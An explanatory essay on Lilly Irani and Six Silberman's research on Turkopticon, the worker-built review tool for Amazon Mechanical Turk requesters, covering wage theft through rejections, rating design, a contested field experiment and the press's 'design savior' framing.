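# Lilly Irani and Six Silberman's scholarship on Turkopticon as design activism

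## How Mechanical Turk works and how it hides its workers

Turkopticon is a website and browser extension that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used to review the people who hired them. Lilly Irani and M. Six Silberman launched it in 2009, then maintained and studied it for a decade. Mechanical Turk was Amazon's online marketplace for small pieces of data work, such as labelling a photograph or copying figures from a receipt into a form, usually for a few cents. It opened in November 2005, and Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026. Many workers called themselves Turkers. Amazon called whoever posted the work a "requester" and a single paid task a "Human Intelligence Task", or HIT.

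Irani and Silberman were not Turkers. When they began in 2008, both were entering graduate school, Irani after four years as a user experience designer at Google and Silberman from non-profits in New York. In *Turkopticon*, a retrospective book chapter, Irani (2025) adds that she had come across similar data workers at Google and disagreed with how the company treated them, and that her mother had done undervalued secretarial data work in the 1970s.

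Irani and Silberman make most of their argument in two papers, both addressed to researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use and design computer systems. *Turkopticon* (2013) is about human computation, in which software calls on people to do steps that computers cannot yet do. They argue that human computation depended on keeping workers out of employers' sight, and they present their tool as a response. In *Stories We Tell About Labor* (2016), they ask why press coverage that celebrated them as designers worked against the Turkers.

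The 2013 paper draws on four years of participation, during which Irani and Silberman ran Turkopticon and posted surveys on Mechanical Turk. Irani also interviewed four employers and attended a large crowdsourcing conference and two smaller meetups. They call this design activism, meaning that they built and maintained a working system to contest the arrangement they were studying. They say they started out biased against that arrangement.

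### One task, from posting to payment

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk for its own catalogue. Vendors uploaded separate entries for identical products, and Amazon's engineers could not write software that caught the duplicates. The company therefore set up an internal site where employees compared entries in their spare time. Amazon then opened the site to outsiders and added payment, as Silberman and Irani describe in *Operating an employer reputation system* (2016). The name comes from a chess-playing "automaton" of about 1770 with a person hidden inside.

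To get labels for ten thousand photographs, a new requester would fill in a web form. An experienced one would write software to post the tasks and collect the answers through the application programming interface (API), which lets one program send instructions to another. In either case the requester wrote the instructions, set a price and a time limit, and decided who could see the task. The requester could require a minimum approval rating (the percentage of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters had approved), a particular self-reported country or a passed qualification test. Any worker who met the requirements could start without anyone reviewing an application.

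A Turker saw the photographs as one line in a long list of task groups, previewed the task, accepted a HIT and worked under a time limit. Most HITs paid less than 50 cents in 2016. One batch from around that time had 136,725 tasks, each paying four cents for finding pictures of named real estate agents.

Paying a person to check every label would cost more than the labels themselves, so requesters left the checking to software. In one arrangement that Silberman and Irani describe, the software has two workers label each photograph and pays both if their answers match. If the answers differ, it posts the photograph a third time, perhaps at a higher price, and pays only the two workers who agree. This rule treats agreement as correctness, so a Turker who looks harder at an ambiguous photograph and labels it correctly gets nothing if the other two agree on a wrong answer.

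Finally, the requester approved or rejected the work. If they did neither within a set period of at most 30 days, the work was approved by default. Requesters who rejected work paid nothing for it. They had to enter a reason, but the form accepted "X" or a full stop.

Requesters could also keep the work they rejected, because the participation agreement that users accepted gave requesters the intellectual property in a submission whether or not they paid for it. The agreement required requesters to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction" but did not define "reasonable". It also kept Amazon out of disputes, on the ground that Amazon was not a party to the transaction between worker and requester. Turkers who complained to Amazon typically got a form reply saying this. Irani and Silberman see a commercial motive too. They argue that Amazon had little reason to put workers' needs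 first, because it earned its fees on the volume of tasks and had more workers than work. Prominent requesters and an anonymous source close to Amazon confirmed to them that requesters had priority.

Silberman and Irani conclude that the rejection feature "effectively legalized wage theft". That slightly overstates the case, since a requester who rejected good work in bad faith broke the clause on reasonable satisfaction. But nobody enforced the clause, and a bad-faith rejection looked exactly like ordinary quality control. Requesters did need quality control, and Silberman and Irani grant that the threat of rejection worked fairly well against people who submitted junk and hoped for payment.

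When a requester rejected a task, the Turker lost the few cents of pay and also dropped in approval rating, by an amount that depended on how many tasks the Turker had already done. Take two invented Turkers, both at 99%, who each have 80 tasks rejected by one requester. The newcomer, who had 198 approvals out of 200, now has 198 out of 280, or about 71%. The veteran, who had 99,000 out of 100,000, now has 99,000 out of 100,080, or about 98.9%. To get back to 99%, both need 7,920 approvals in a row, 99 for every rejection. The veteran can earn those almost anywhere on the site, but the newcomer can no longer see most of the decent tasks. Irani reports that Turkers in this position had to rebuild their ratings on the worst-paid work.

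The two careers are hypothetical, but the figure of 80 comes from a real case. Sherry Stanley, a Turker in West Virginia who later became Turkopticon's lead organizer, did about 80 HITs for one requester. The requester rejected them, and neither the requester nor Amazon answered her.

Amazon let requesters screen out workers with approval rates below 95%, but gave workers no way to see how often a requester rejected submissions. In *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010) trace many of the Turkers' difficulties to this asymmetry.

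### The argument about invisibility

Piecework with data is older than the web. Irani and Silberman cite DialAmerica, an American firm that sent home workers cards with names on them and paid them per card to find the matching telephone numbers. In a 1985 case, courts found that these workers were employees and that the firm owed them the minimum wage. Amazon required Turkers to agree that they were independent contractors, who have no claim to the minimum wage. Irani and Silberman consider it new that a programmer could build pieceworkers' labor into a program.

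Irani and Silberman begin with how Amazon marketed Mechanical Turk. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, introduced it to an audience at MIT in 2006 as "human-as-a-service", a play on software-as-a-service. A programmer who uses software as a service sends a request over the internet and gets a result, without having to think about where the machine is or who keeps it running. Bezos's phrase implied that people could be treated the same way, and the product matched the phrase. Amazon sold Mechanical Turk alongside its data storage and computing time, and workers appeared to requesters as strings of letters and digits. In *What's Fair?*, a report on the pair's first 16 months of contact with the platform, Silberman recounts a March 2010 talk to requesters in which Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice president in charge of Mechanical Turk, said that Amazon had wanted "to create an API to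 human judgment."

Irani and Silberman then draw on Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, two scholars of how technical systems fit into working life. They argue that a system becomes infrastructure when people use it so fluently that they stop noticing it, and that it becomes visible again when it breaks. Electricity is infrastructure for someone reading by a lamp, but it is the daily work of an engineer at the substation. Star and Ruhleder therefore ask when something is infrastructure, and Irani and Silberman also ask for whom. A requester who posts ten thousand photographs in the evening and finds them labeled in the morning can forget that Mechanical Turk exists, but Turkers can't, because they have to decide whether a stranger will pay them.

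The two experiences are connected because Turkers bore the consequences when tasks went wrong. Silberman, Irani and Ross collected complaints about faulty tasks, inadequate instructions and impossible time limits. In each case, the failure appeared in the worker's statistics but not the requester's.

Irani and Silberman argue that by hiding workers behind forms and APIs, Mechanical Turk helped requesters see themselves as builders of innovative technology rather than as employers responsible for working conditions. Irani developed the point in a solo article, *The Cultural Work of Microwork*, published in *New Media & Society* in 2013. She claims that such platforms, besides getting tasks done, produce a difference between people who count as innovators and people who count as menial labour, and ease the tension of having both in one industry. Cheap, fast labour also makes failed experiments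 less expensive, which lets innovators keep experimenting.

In a 2012 essay for the magazine Limn, Irani quotes Dahn Tamir, a large-scale requester, who told her that being wrong on Mechanical Turk hardly mattered, since it cost "a few bucks". She likens Tamir's feeling to a skilled user's pleasure in commanding a computer. A start-up using Mechanical Turk could also promise investors that it would cope with sudden growth without hiring.

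A Turker could write to the requester to dispute a rejection, but Amazon did not require an answer. Tamir explained to Irani that reading the email cost more than the task had paid. "Rick", Irani's pseudonym for the chief executive of a crowdsourcing start-up, treated complaints as data about an algorithm. If one way of checking answers set off many complaints, his team would look into changing the rule, but it rarely went back to pay the people who had complained. The checking software also filtered out wrong answers given in protest. Leaving was the only form of struggle the platform allowed for, but a Turker who left in disgust made no difference because tens of thousands of other workers were available.

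Four formal interviews are not many, and the account of disputes relies mostly on Tamir and Rick. The problem they describe is also largely one of cost. If reading a message costs more than the task was worth, a requester may leave it unread even with a vivid sense of the worker who sent it. Cost alone would then explain the silence, without any theory of invisibility.

Tasks paid so little that requesters couldn't afford to write to workers individually, and Amazon's design made it easy not to communicate at all. Amazon let requesters ignore messages without penalty and concealed their rejection rates. Requesters could still afford to reach workers as a group. Silberman and Irani describe some who explained technical errors on the workers' public forums, where one post could reach many people, and who kept the workers' goodwill after accidental rejections. The claim about requesters' self-image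 is plausible and fits what Tamir said, but nobody tested whether requesters who could see their workers treated them better.

Chiarella defended the design, telling Irani in 2009 that minimal contact kept requesters from discriminating by race or gender. People whom employers elsewhere turned away at interviews had reason to value this protection, but it was incomplete. Requesters could filter workers by country and often did, using country as a proxy for cultural knowledge. The design also let big firms hide their identities. LinkedIn, for example, posted business cards for transcription under the name "Oscar Smith".

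### What 67 Turkers asked for

In October 2008 Irani posted a HIT that asked for a haiku on any subject. Forty-nine people agreed to publication, and five of their poems were about the uncertainty of payment ("You may get paid, maybe not"). To learn more, Irani and Silberman gathered their first systematic evidence from workers through a second HIT, which asked Turkers to write a "Workers' Bill of Rights". Sixty-seven agreed to have their answers published, and Irani and Silberman sorted these by recurring topic.

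| Concern | Answers, out of 67 |
|---|---|
| Unfair or arbitrary rejection | 35 |
| Faster payment | 26 |
| Fair pay in general | 14 |
| Unresponsive requesters or Amazon staff | 8 |
| A minimum wage or minimum payment per HIT | 7 |

The two rows on pay should not be added together, because the 14 people in one appear to include the 7 in the other. In Silberman's earlier report, the 14 are everyone who mentioned a minimum, fairer pay or both. Martin, Hanrahan, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Being A Turker* (2014), an outside study of Turkers, highlight much the same topics from the answers: rejection, slow payment, low wages and poor communication.

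Irani and Silberman deliberately chose a provocative question. They knew from experience that people paid by the task give short answers to open questions, and this one drew longer, more detailed replies. But it also invited grievances, because asking for a bill of rights suggests that rights are missing. The respondents had also picked this HIT from a list and then consented to publication. The figure of 35 out of 67 therefore doesn't show that half of all Turkers suffer unfair rejection.

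The survey was also biased in the other direction, because anyone whom rejections had already driven off the platform could not answer. It can still show which complaints came to mind unprompted. Workers brought up rejection five times as often as a minimum wage, although the question did not mention rejection. Irani repeated the survey in 2013 with similar results, which Silberman and Irani take as a sign that little had changed in five years. This is weak evidence, because the same leading question would tend to draw the same kind of answer.

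At about the same time, the economist John Horton asked Turkers what percentage of requesters treated workers honestly and fairly. He concluded that talk of rampant exploitation was a mischaracterization, because workers rated their chances of fair treatment online at least as highly as offline. Silberman objects that Horton never examined what his respondents meant by "fairly". Counting requesters also ignores how much work each one posts. According to a 2015 study that Silberman and Irani cite, a tenth of requesters posted 98% of the tasks, so a Turker could truthfully call most requesters honest and still spend the week working for a dishonest one. Even so, Horton's finding is a reason not to treat the 67 answers as representative of the average Turker.

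### Turkers who liked the work

Irani and Silberman report much that does not fit well with their starting point. Three of the 67 respondents said they liked the platform as it was. Several asked for a union, while several others volunteered that they disliked unions. Irani and Silberman also write in the 2013 paper that for every Turker who needed the money for rent or groceries, another worked for fun or to kill time.

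Most Turkers worked at least partly for pay, and a minority depended on it, according to figures Irani and Silberman report. In a February 2009 survey of 878 Turkers, 91% mentioned money as a motive and 42% mentioned passing the time, so many evidently named both. A year later, in data from the New York University researcher Panos Ipeirotis, 25% of Indian and 13% of American respondents called Mechanical Turk their primary source of income.

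The argument about invisibility holds despite the mixed evidence on how many workers relied on the income, because it concerns the terms of the work, which were the same for everyone. A hobbyist whose answer disagreed with the majority lost the payment and the rating points just as a full-time Turker did, with no more right of appeal. The mixed evidence does limit claims about how much harm those terms did, since losing four cents and some of an approval rating is a threat to someone who pays bills with the work but only an irritation to someone filling a dull afternoon.

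A more general objection is that Turkers chose the work, so it must have been better than their alternatives. The researchers largely concede the premise. Silberman, Irani and Ross say their list of problems does not show that workers would be better off without Mechanical Turk, and they quote a forum exchange in which one Turker fears that Amazon might shut the service down and another pleads with the first not to say so. Irani and Silberman (2016) credit the platform with providing stopgap work for people who had few options because of geography, limited mobility or a poor local economy.

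Irani and Silberman answer this objection in *Interrupting invisibilities, bridging worlds*, an essay published under the joint name Irani-Silberman. They point out that the fact that a bargain leaves both sides better off doesn't explain how one side came to have such poor alternatives, or why this bargain had to leave workers without recourse when they weren't paid. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Krystal Kauffman writes that she began turking in 2015, after an illness made it necessary to work from home. She rejects the idea that people like her simply chose low pay, saying she had "no meaningful choice". The income figures suggest that most Turkers were not in her position. But the objection fails for them too, since a person can be glad of a job and still have a fair complaint about unpaid work.

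Because Turkers disagreed, Irani and Silberman found no common programme to build for. So they followed Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar of science, who argues that people with lasting differences can still form alliances around a particular cause. A hobbyist who distrusts unions and a parent who buys groceries with the earnings both want to know, before they start a task, whether the requester pays.

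## What Turkopticon does and what it changed for workers

Turkers wrote their reviews on the Turkopticon website, and the browser extension showed the results on Amazon's pages. When a Turker opened the list of tasks, the extension searched the page for links containing a requester's ID, the unique code that Amazon gave each account. It put a small button next to each requester's name and fetched any reviews stored under that ID. A Turker who moved the mouse over the button saw four average scores, each from 1 to 5, with links to read the full reviews or add one. The extension ran in the worker's browser, so it needed no cooperation from Amazon.

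Irani and Silberman took the four scores from the answers to their bill-of-rights survey:

- **Communicativity:** how responsive the requester had been to workers' messages
- **Generosity:** how well the requester paid for the time the tasks took
- **Fairness:** how fair the requester had been in approving or rejecting work
- **Promptness:** how quickly the requester had approved the work and paid

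Irani and Silberman kept the scores separate because Turkers disagreed about what made a good requester. Some wanted a quick response, for example, and others did not care. Separate scores put Haraway's idea of alliances into practice by letting people with different priorities add to the same record. Reviewers also had to write a comment, which helped readers decide whom to believe.

### From class project to working tool

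The first version took 48 hours to build. In the doctoral dissertation *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work*, Silberman (2015) recalls that the pair were taking a class with the artist Beatriz da Costa in autumn 2008 and planned only to draw mock-ups, but da Costa encouraged them to make something that worked. They hoped to show Amazon how easily it could build its own rating system. The project belonged to tactical media, a tradition of activist art that makes urgent, provocative interruptions. Turkopticon let workers watch employers, and its name plays on the panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates behave because they never know whether a guard is watching.

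Turkopticon needed some reviews before it could be useful to workers. In January 2009, Lukas Biewald paid Turkers to review 53 prolific requesters on a list Irani had drawn up. Biewald was a co-founder of Dolores Labs, a company that posted large amounts of work on Mechanical Turk and later renamed itself CrowdFlower. The 2013 paper gives the number of these first reviews as 300. Silberman's dissertation gives it as 223, which is probably right, since the dissertation follows the emails and the database day by day.

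Biewald wanted something different from the tool than Irani and Silberman did. He told Irani he would love Mechanical Turk to be a "more open, honest market place". On this view, the problem was that workers lacked information about requesters, and reviews would fix it by rewarding good requesters and pressuring bad ones. Irani and Silberman wanted to draw attention to exploitation. Even with perfect information, a Turker might find nothing that paid more than $2 an hour, and would have no way to appeal a rejection. They accepted Biewald's help anyway, and describe it as another partial alliance.

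Silberman suspects that Biewald may have expected Turkers to rate CrowdFlower well, but by 2011 they knew it mainly for varied tasks and uniformly low pay. In 2012 a worker sued the company over the minimum wage, and the parties settled in 2015. By January 2016, according to Silberman and Irani, CrowdFlower had more low ratings on Turkopticon than any other requester.

### Protecting reviewers and checking reviews

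Turkers feared that requesters would punish them for posting bad reviews, so Turkopticon showed only fragments of a reviewer's email address. The fragments linked to everything else the reviewer had written, which let readers judge that person's record without learning their identity.

For two years nobody moderated the site. Then, as requesters reviewed themselves and abusive language drove some workers away, Irani and Silberman introduced flagging. Any user could flag a review, but it disappeared only if a moderator added a second flag. They invited the most prolific reviewers to be moderators, posted the names on a popular workers' forum for a week and went ahead when nobody objected. They decided against letting all users vote because requesters could open accounts too, or pay Turkers to vote reviews down.

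Irani and Silberman hoped that sharing reviews would lead workers to become a "public", a term they borrow for a group that forms around a common problem and tries to solve it. They meant mutual aid as an intermediate step, because people who relied on one another's warnings might later act together.

In the meantime, the tool kept the argument about crowd work going. In *From Critical Design to Critical Infrastructure*, Irani and Silberman (2014) compare it to what the design scholar Carl DiSalvo calls adversarial design, which aims to keep a political disagreement visible rather than settle it. They write that Turkopticon "was never meant to be a solution to the problems of crowdsourcing".

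In the 2014 essay, Irani and Silberman also make a case for maintenance. Designers get credit for inventing things, but Turkopticon survived because people kept repairing it. In 2014, for example, Amazon made a tiny change to the code of its task list that broke the extension for everyone. Irani and Silberman fixed it within a day, but in the meantime some Turkers said they felt they were "flying blind" and stopped work. Irani and Silberman argue that such repairs build solidarity, because users, moderators and programmers get to know one another as they solve problems together. On the project's mailing list, people discussed bugs and also debated what requesters ought to pay.

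The evidence for this is Irani and Silberman's own experience, which Silberman described less hopefully a year later. Users often fought over how to rate requesters, and Silberman writes that he and Irani had mostly stopped engaging with the substance of those arguments. Maintaining Turkopticon did create working relationships with the moderators. It is much harder to say whether it created solidarity among the tens of thousands of users who only looked at the scores.

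### Numbers as a compromise

Irani and Silberman distrusted ratings because they thought a score flattened experiences that depended on a worker's circumstances, and they knew that powerful institutions often misuse such numbers. They used ratings anyway because a Turker might work for many requesters in one sitting and could not read a long account of each. They call this tactical quantification, meaning the use of numbers because they are "partial, fast, and cheap", without claiming that they are accurate.

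The drawback was clearest in the generosity score. Irani and Silberman report that a task averaging $2 an hour could seem generous to a worker in India and insulting to one in the United States. If half the reviewers are Indian and give such a task 5, and the other half are American and give it 1, the average is 3, which reflects neither group's judgment. The score also depends on who reviews the task. If three quarters of the reviewers are American, roughly their share of active workers by 2015, the average falls to 2 although the task and the pay are the same.

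This problem affected ratings of fairness and promptness less, since a rejection or a three-week wait is bad for workers anywhere. The compromise therefore worked best for the complaint Turkers had raised most often.

### How many people used it

When the 2013 paper came out, people had installed the extension more than 7,000 times. Silberman and Irani reported that by January 2016, Turkopticon had 56,000 registered accounts, about 35,000 users of the extension and 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. They believed most professional Turkers used it.

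Far fewer people wrote reviews than read them. In the month ending January 17, 2016, 1,205 people posted 5,205 reviews. In a typical month, most reviewers posted one review, while a dozen or so posted more than 50.

In her 2025 chapter, Irani gives a much larger number, 20,000 workers writing reviews each month at the peak. This is almost certainly a mistake. By January 2015 only about 13,900 people had ever written a review, according to Silberman, and a year later the number writing reviews each month was still around 1,000. *Stories We Tell About Labor* gives 20,000 as the number of monthly visitors, which is probably where her figure comes from.

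### Did the reviews help?

Anyone could post anything on Turkopticon, so the scores might have been worthless. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020), the University of Minnesota economists Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov tested them. One research assistant picked tasks from requesters with good, bad or no ratings. A second did the tasks without knowing the requesters' ratings, so the ratings could not affect how hard the assistant worked.

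| Requester's rating | Tasks submitted | Rejected | Average days until decision | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 223 | 3 | 1.7 | $2.83 |
| None | 164 | 7 | 2.3 | $1.96 |
| Bad | 211 | 15 | 3.7 | $1.99 |

Effective pay, which counts rejected work as zero, was about 40% higher with well-rated requesters than with the others. Good and bad requesters advertised almost the same price, about 28 cents a task, so a Turker could not have told them apart from the listing.

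About a fifth of the pay gap between good and bad requesters came from rejections, and the rest from tasks that took longer. The calculation doesn't capture the full harm of rejection, the workers' main complaint, because it leaves out the damage to their approval ratings. The hourly figures also reflect the speed of a single assistant. The difference in pay is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), though there is stronger evidence for the difference in rejections (p = 0.003).

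The experiment shows that the ratings were informative, but not that Turkopticon raised wages by 40%. Good requesters posted a limited number of tasks, so a Turker who used the ratings to find them might only have taken tasks that another Turker would otherwise have done. Benson and colleagues point out that this competition makes it surprising that Turkers shared good requesters' names at all.

Turkopticon could benefit workers as a whole only if requesters behaved better, and the evidence that they did is anecdotal. One requester told Silberman and Irani that a bad reputation on Turkopticon made it effectively impossible to attract good workers. In *Software Aims to Ensure Fairness in Crowdsourcing Projects*, a 2013 news report in Communications of the ACM, Irani said she had heard requesters at conferences say that they now needed a good reputation with workers. But she also said, "I can't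 say that crowdsource wages have gone up", and noted that requesters who upset workers sometimes opened a new account. Amazon made this harder in July 2014, when it began to require a legal name and a tax or Social Security number.

### An experiment on workers who had not agreed to it

Benson and colleagues also tested whether Turkers acted on the ratings. In July 2014 they created 36 requesters with invented names. On Turkopticon, they gave 12 requesters good reviews and another 12 bad reviews, with 8 to 12 reviews each, and left the other 12 without any. Over three days the requesters took turns, an hour at a time, posting the same task, which paid 20 cents for finding the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt.

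In the economists' preferred analysis, the well-reviewed requesters received work 84% faster than the badly reviewed ones, and those without reviews received it 36% faster than the badly reviewed ones. The quality of the work was about the same. The effect of a typical bad reputation was probably smaller, because the invented bad requesters had the lowest possible score from every reviewer, which was rare on the real site. But only 55 of 100 Turkers in a separate survey mentioned using Turkopticon, so the effect on those who used it must have been larger than the average.

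Silberman and Irani cite these results as evidence that reputation matters, but call the experiment "ethically fraught". Silberman explains that before the experiment, the pair had discussed possible studies with one of the economists, made clear that Turkopticon was not available for experimental manipulation, and offered existing data instead. The discussion lapsed, and Turkers later noticed dozens of suspicious requesters and reviewers. Some thought Turkopticon was under attack. Some stopped working because they no longer knew which reviews to trust, and others spent unpaid hours investigating.

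On the third afternoon a worker posted a list of the 24 reviewed requesters on Reddit, and the economists explained themselves about an hour later. They paid everyone who had done the tasks and apologized for the frustration. Two Turkopticon moderators complained to the ethics board at the economists' university. The board had approved the study and, as far as Silberman knew, took no formal action.

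Benson and colleagues say it would be unethical to shut Turkopticon down deliberately for research. But Silberman writes that for workers who stopped trusting the reviews, the effect was the same as if the whole system had been down. Paying for the receipts did not make up for that, because some of the Turkers who lost time never did one.

### Where the tool failed

The economists' fake reviews exploited a weakness that requesters had already found. Turkopticon could not check that a reviewer had worked for the requester under review, or was a worker at all, so some requesters praised themselves. Moderators looked for signs of fake reviews in email addresses and reviewing histories. In 2014, researchers on another project found a way to link an account to a real Mechanical Turk worker, but Amazon had disabled it by November 2015.

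Some Turkers also misused the site. Silberman and Irani had built strong protection for workers against requesters but had prepared much less for workers who harmed requesters. They received reports of workers who threatened to post bad reviews unless a requester paid for work that both sides knew was poor, and heard that the threat sometimes succeeded. In the worst case they describe, a graduate student running a survey had blocked workers, apparently just to stop people from answering twice. New requesters often did not know that a block could put a worker's account at risk. One Turker warned others in a review, and in May 2013 another posted the student's personal details underneath and urged people to report him. The student received threatening messages, sometimes dozens a day. Silberman removed the details only after a month-long email exchange.

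The most persistent problem was disagreement over the scores. Irani and Silberman deliberately left a 5 for generosity undefined, and in the early years this led Turkers to discuss what good treatment was. Later, experienced users had settled on their own standards and resented newcomers who did not share them. In late 2013 one experienced user complained on Reddit about "incompetent users" who gave full marks to a task paying a dollar an hour. When the averages became unreliable, Turkers had to read the reviews one by one, so the scores no longer saved them time.

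In autumn 2015 Silberman, Irani and active users drafted a new form that asked mostly for facts. Reviewers would report on a particular task instead of the requester in general, saying what it paid, how long it took, how many days they waited for a decision and whether the requester rejected the work. The extension could then show an hourly wage and a rejection rate. This would solve the problem of the $2 task, because an Indian and an American worker would both see "$2 an hour" and could decide for themselves. But a longer form takes more effort, and earlier discussions had raised the worry that it would become "bubble hell". In January 2016 the new form was still only a proposal, mainly because nobody had time to program it.

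### Inside or outside the platform

Amazon could have supplied much of this information itself. At least one Turker asked it to publish requesters' rejection rates, but it had not done so by 2016. Silberman and Irani use this example to compare reputation systems run by platforms with those run by independent groups. A platform has complete data and paid staff, but it also has a reason to rate its clients leniently because it depends on their fees. An independent group doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it has to ask workers for the data and find money to keep operating.

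Irani and Silberman suggest some ways around the dilemma. A law could require platforms to pay for a reputation system run by a separate organization, much as newspapers used to keep their editors apart from their advertising departments. Regulators could audit a platform's own system, or workers could own the platform. The pair had tested none of these proposals, but the first deals directly with both of Turkopticon's weaknesses, its lack of data and money.

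Turkopticon's independence also suited Amazon. Irani and Silberman raise this objection themselves in the 2013 paper, writing that the tool "sustains and legitimizes" Mechanical Turk "by helping safeguard its workers". They had hoped to embarrass Amazon into protecting workers, but volunteers and research grants provided some of that protection instead, at no cost to the company. In February 2015, Amazon's support staff recommended Turkopticon in an email reply to a Turker, which Silberman prints at the start of the dissertation.

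It is harder to show that the tool kept Mechanical Turk going. Benson and colleagues studied seven Turkopticon server failures, which lasted about ten hours on average. Total work on Mechanical Turk did not fall. Badly rated requesters were hardly affected, which suggests that Turkopticon's users were already avoiding them. Well-rated requesters lost labor if few workers knew them and gained it if they were already familiar. The failures were too short to show how a permanent closure would have affected Amazon. But if Irani and Silberman had shut Turkopticon down in protest, the first to suffer would probably have been small, fair requesters and the Turkers trying to find them.

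## Why the authors came to distrust the role of designer

At first, Irani and Silberman found it useful to be seen as technologists. In their essay of about 2013, they explain that publishing in technical venues and running a working system made the project look familiar to the community they were criticizing. They presented at industry meetups, in the same room as the executives in charge of Mechanical Turk. By 2016 they thought their standing as technologists was hurting Turkers.

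In *Stories We Tell About Labor*, Irani and Silberman build their case mainly from press coverage. They had wanted publicity, and between 2009 and 2015 they got 15 news articles, in outlets including New Scientist, Slate and The Verge. Turkers followed the coverage closely, and TurkerNation, a worker-run forum, had a thread for discussing articles and papers about Mechanical Turk. From the forums and from meeting workers in person, Irani and Silberman learned that some Turkers objected to stories meant to help them.

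### Two complaints about the coverage

One Turker pointed out on a forum that the articles shared a plot in which technologists had created a digital sweatshop and other technologists, the makers of Turkopticon, had come along to fix it. The Turkers came across as dopes. Irani and Silberman call this the design savior complex, after the criticism that development work lets white saviors perform the rescue of others.

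Their main example is a 2013 headline in The Verge, "Union 2.0: how a browser plug-in is organizing Amazon's micro-laborers", which describes the plug-in as doing the organizing. It also presents a review site as the next version of the labor union, although Turkers disagreed about unions and some already thought of TurkerNation as an informal one. The article discussed the forums briefly but focused on the plug-in and its designers.

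The second complaint came from Kristy Milland, who ran TurkerNation. Journalists had tried to shock readers by reporting that Turkers earned $1 to $2 an hour. Milland observed that some readers, who had not known data work was so cheap, came to the site expecting to hire people at that rate. The figures came from Irani and Silberman's informal surveys, so the two had helped advertise the low wages they were protesting.

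Irani and Silberman add that sweatshop stories made low pay look reasonable by presenting the work as mindless. Even enthusiasts such as Jeff Howe, author of the book *Crowdsourcing*, wrote this way. In 2008 he described the work as "dull, brainless, low-paid tasks" that everyone wished computers could do, and illustrated the point with a picture of a primate at a computer. Low pay seems like a temporary problem if machines will soon take over the job, but Amazon kept Mechanical Turk open for 18 years after Howe wrote this.

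### What the articles left out

Tens of thousands of Turkers gathered on two large worker-run forums. They raised money for hosting, taught newcomers, told requesters about flaws in their tasks and sometimes coordinated refusals to work. Some lent money to members in trouble. Irani and Silberman knew of some of these forums when they built Turkopticon and deliberately avoided duplicating them.

Turkers also extended Turkopticon without its founders' knowledge. For years the site ran on a shared server that Irani and Silberman themselves paid for, and it slowed down as more people used it. A Turker called Miku ran a mirror, a copy of the site for times when the original was too slow. Many Turkers knew about the mirror before Irani and Silberman discovered it in 2013.

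In 2014 a worker showed Irani and Silberman Great HIT Export, a script by the Turker Tjololo. Someone who found a good task could use the script to generate code and paste it into a forum post, where it displayed the task's details and the requester's Turkopticon scores. This suited Turkers who wanted the scores but preferred to talk to people on their own forum. They could also show the rating bars as rows of radiation symbols or hammers and sickles. By the time of the 2016 paper, four other versions of the script were available, including one without the Turkopticon reviews.

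Irani and Silberman think journalists overlooked the forums because running them did not look like invention. The forums used existing software, depended on daily moderation and had few launches to report. Turkopticon, by contrast, had a name, a launch and two designers to interview.

The paper also challenges the idea that Turkers were unskilled. A Turker known as clickhappier calculated from Panos Ipeirotis's data that nearly 58% of the most active workers had at least a bachelor's degree. But their education didn't make four-cent tasks less dull, and much of the work may still have been as repetitive as the journalists thought.

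### An offer to buy Turkopticon

An unnamed start-up offered to buy Turkopticon from Irani and Silberman, assuming that the site's designers and founders owned its value. Irani and Silberman declined because much of that value came from reviews that Turkers had written. Without the reviews, they write, Turkopticon would be worthless.

The offer to buy Turkopticon shows why it matters who gets credit for the site. In a news story, crediting the designers may only flatter them, but in a sale it decides who gets the money. If Irani and Silberman had accepted, the buyer would have acquired years of warnings that Turkers had written for one another without pay. Because the founders controlled the site, the Turkers had no power to stop a sale and depended on the founders' scruples.

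### Creative and routine labor

Irani and Silberman argue that the articles reflected a widespread belief that creative workers produce economic value and routine workers merely carry out their plans. They find the same division in the work of the social theorist Manuel Castells. He distinguishes "self-programmable" labor, done by people who innovate and largely control their own work, from "generic" labor, done by people who carry out assigned tasks. He compares generic workers to "human terminals" that machines can easily replace.

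By 2015, technology writers were making a similar distinction between jobs "above the API" and "below the API". A programmer who writes software to send out tasks works above the API, and a Turker or an Uber driver who receives them works below it. People who draw this distinction usually advise workers to move up into design, marketing or entrepreneurship. That may be good advice for an individual worker, but it doesn't help whoever takes over the job.

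Irani and Silberman admit that they had described Mechanical Turk in much the same terms. Their earlier argument about worker invisibility relied on requesters being able to direct people through code. They keep that argument but reject the inference that people who do programmed work are incapable of anything else. Miku and Tjololo did generic labor for pay and, in their own time, built tools that other Turkers relied on.

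The ranking of designers above makers is much older than software. Irani and Silberman cite the historian Adrian Forty, who traces the design profession to industrial England. Manufacturers facing a glut of similar goods hired designers to make theirs stand out, while artisans became wage workers on assembly lines. Arindam Dutta extends this history to colonial India, where British designers relied on Indian artisans to reproduce their designs in quantity. On this account, designers got their status from a division of labor that lowered the status of the people who made things. This history makes the ranking look less natural, but it doesn't show that it influenced journalists in 2013.

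### From a translation to an investor

Irani and Silberman argue that showing the public that Turkers are creative too would not be enough, because companies already profit from that creativity. They ask readers to imagine a Turker who translates English phrases into Italian at home, perhaps with parents who provide food and housing. A start-up buys the translations, paying by the phrase rather than by the hour, and may know little about how to translate well. It wants to prove to investors that it can partly automate translation, so that they will fund its salaries and office rent.

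The Turker's skill may come from a love of Italian poetry and Hollywood films, and the parents' support makes it possible to work for so little. The start-up paid for neither, yet it owns the usable translation that both help produce for a few cents. The anthropologist Anna Tsing uses the term "salvage accumulation" for the way a business takes value that people created outside capitalist production and turns it into its own assets. Companies can do this without planning or even understanding the work they benefit from.

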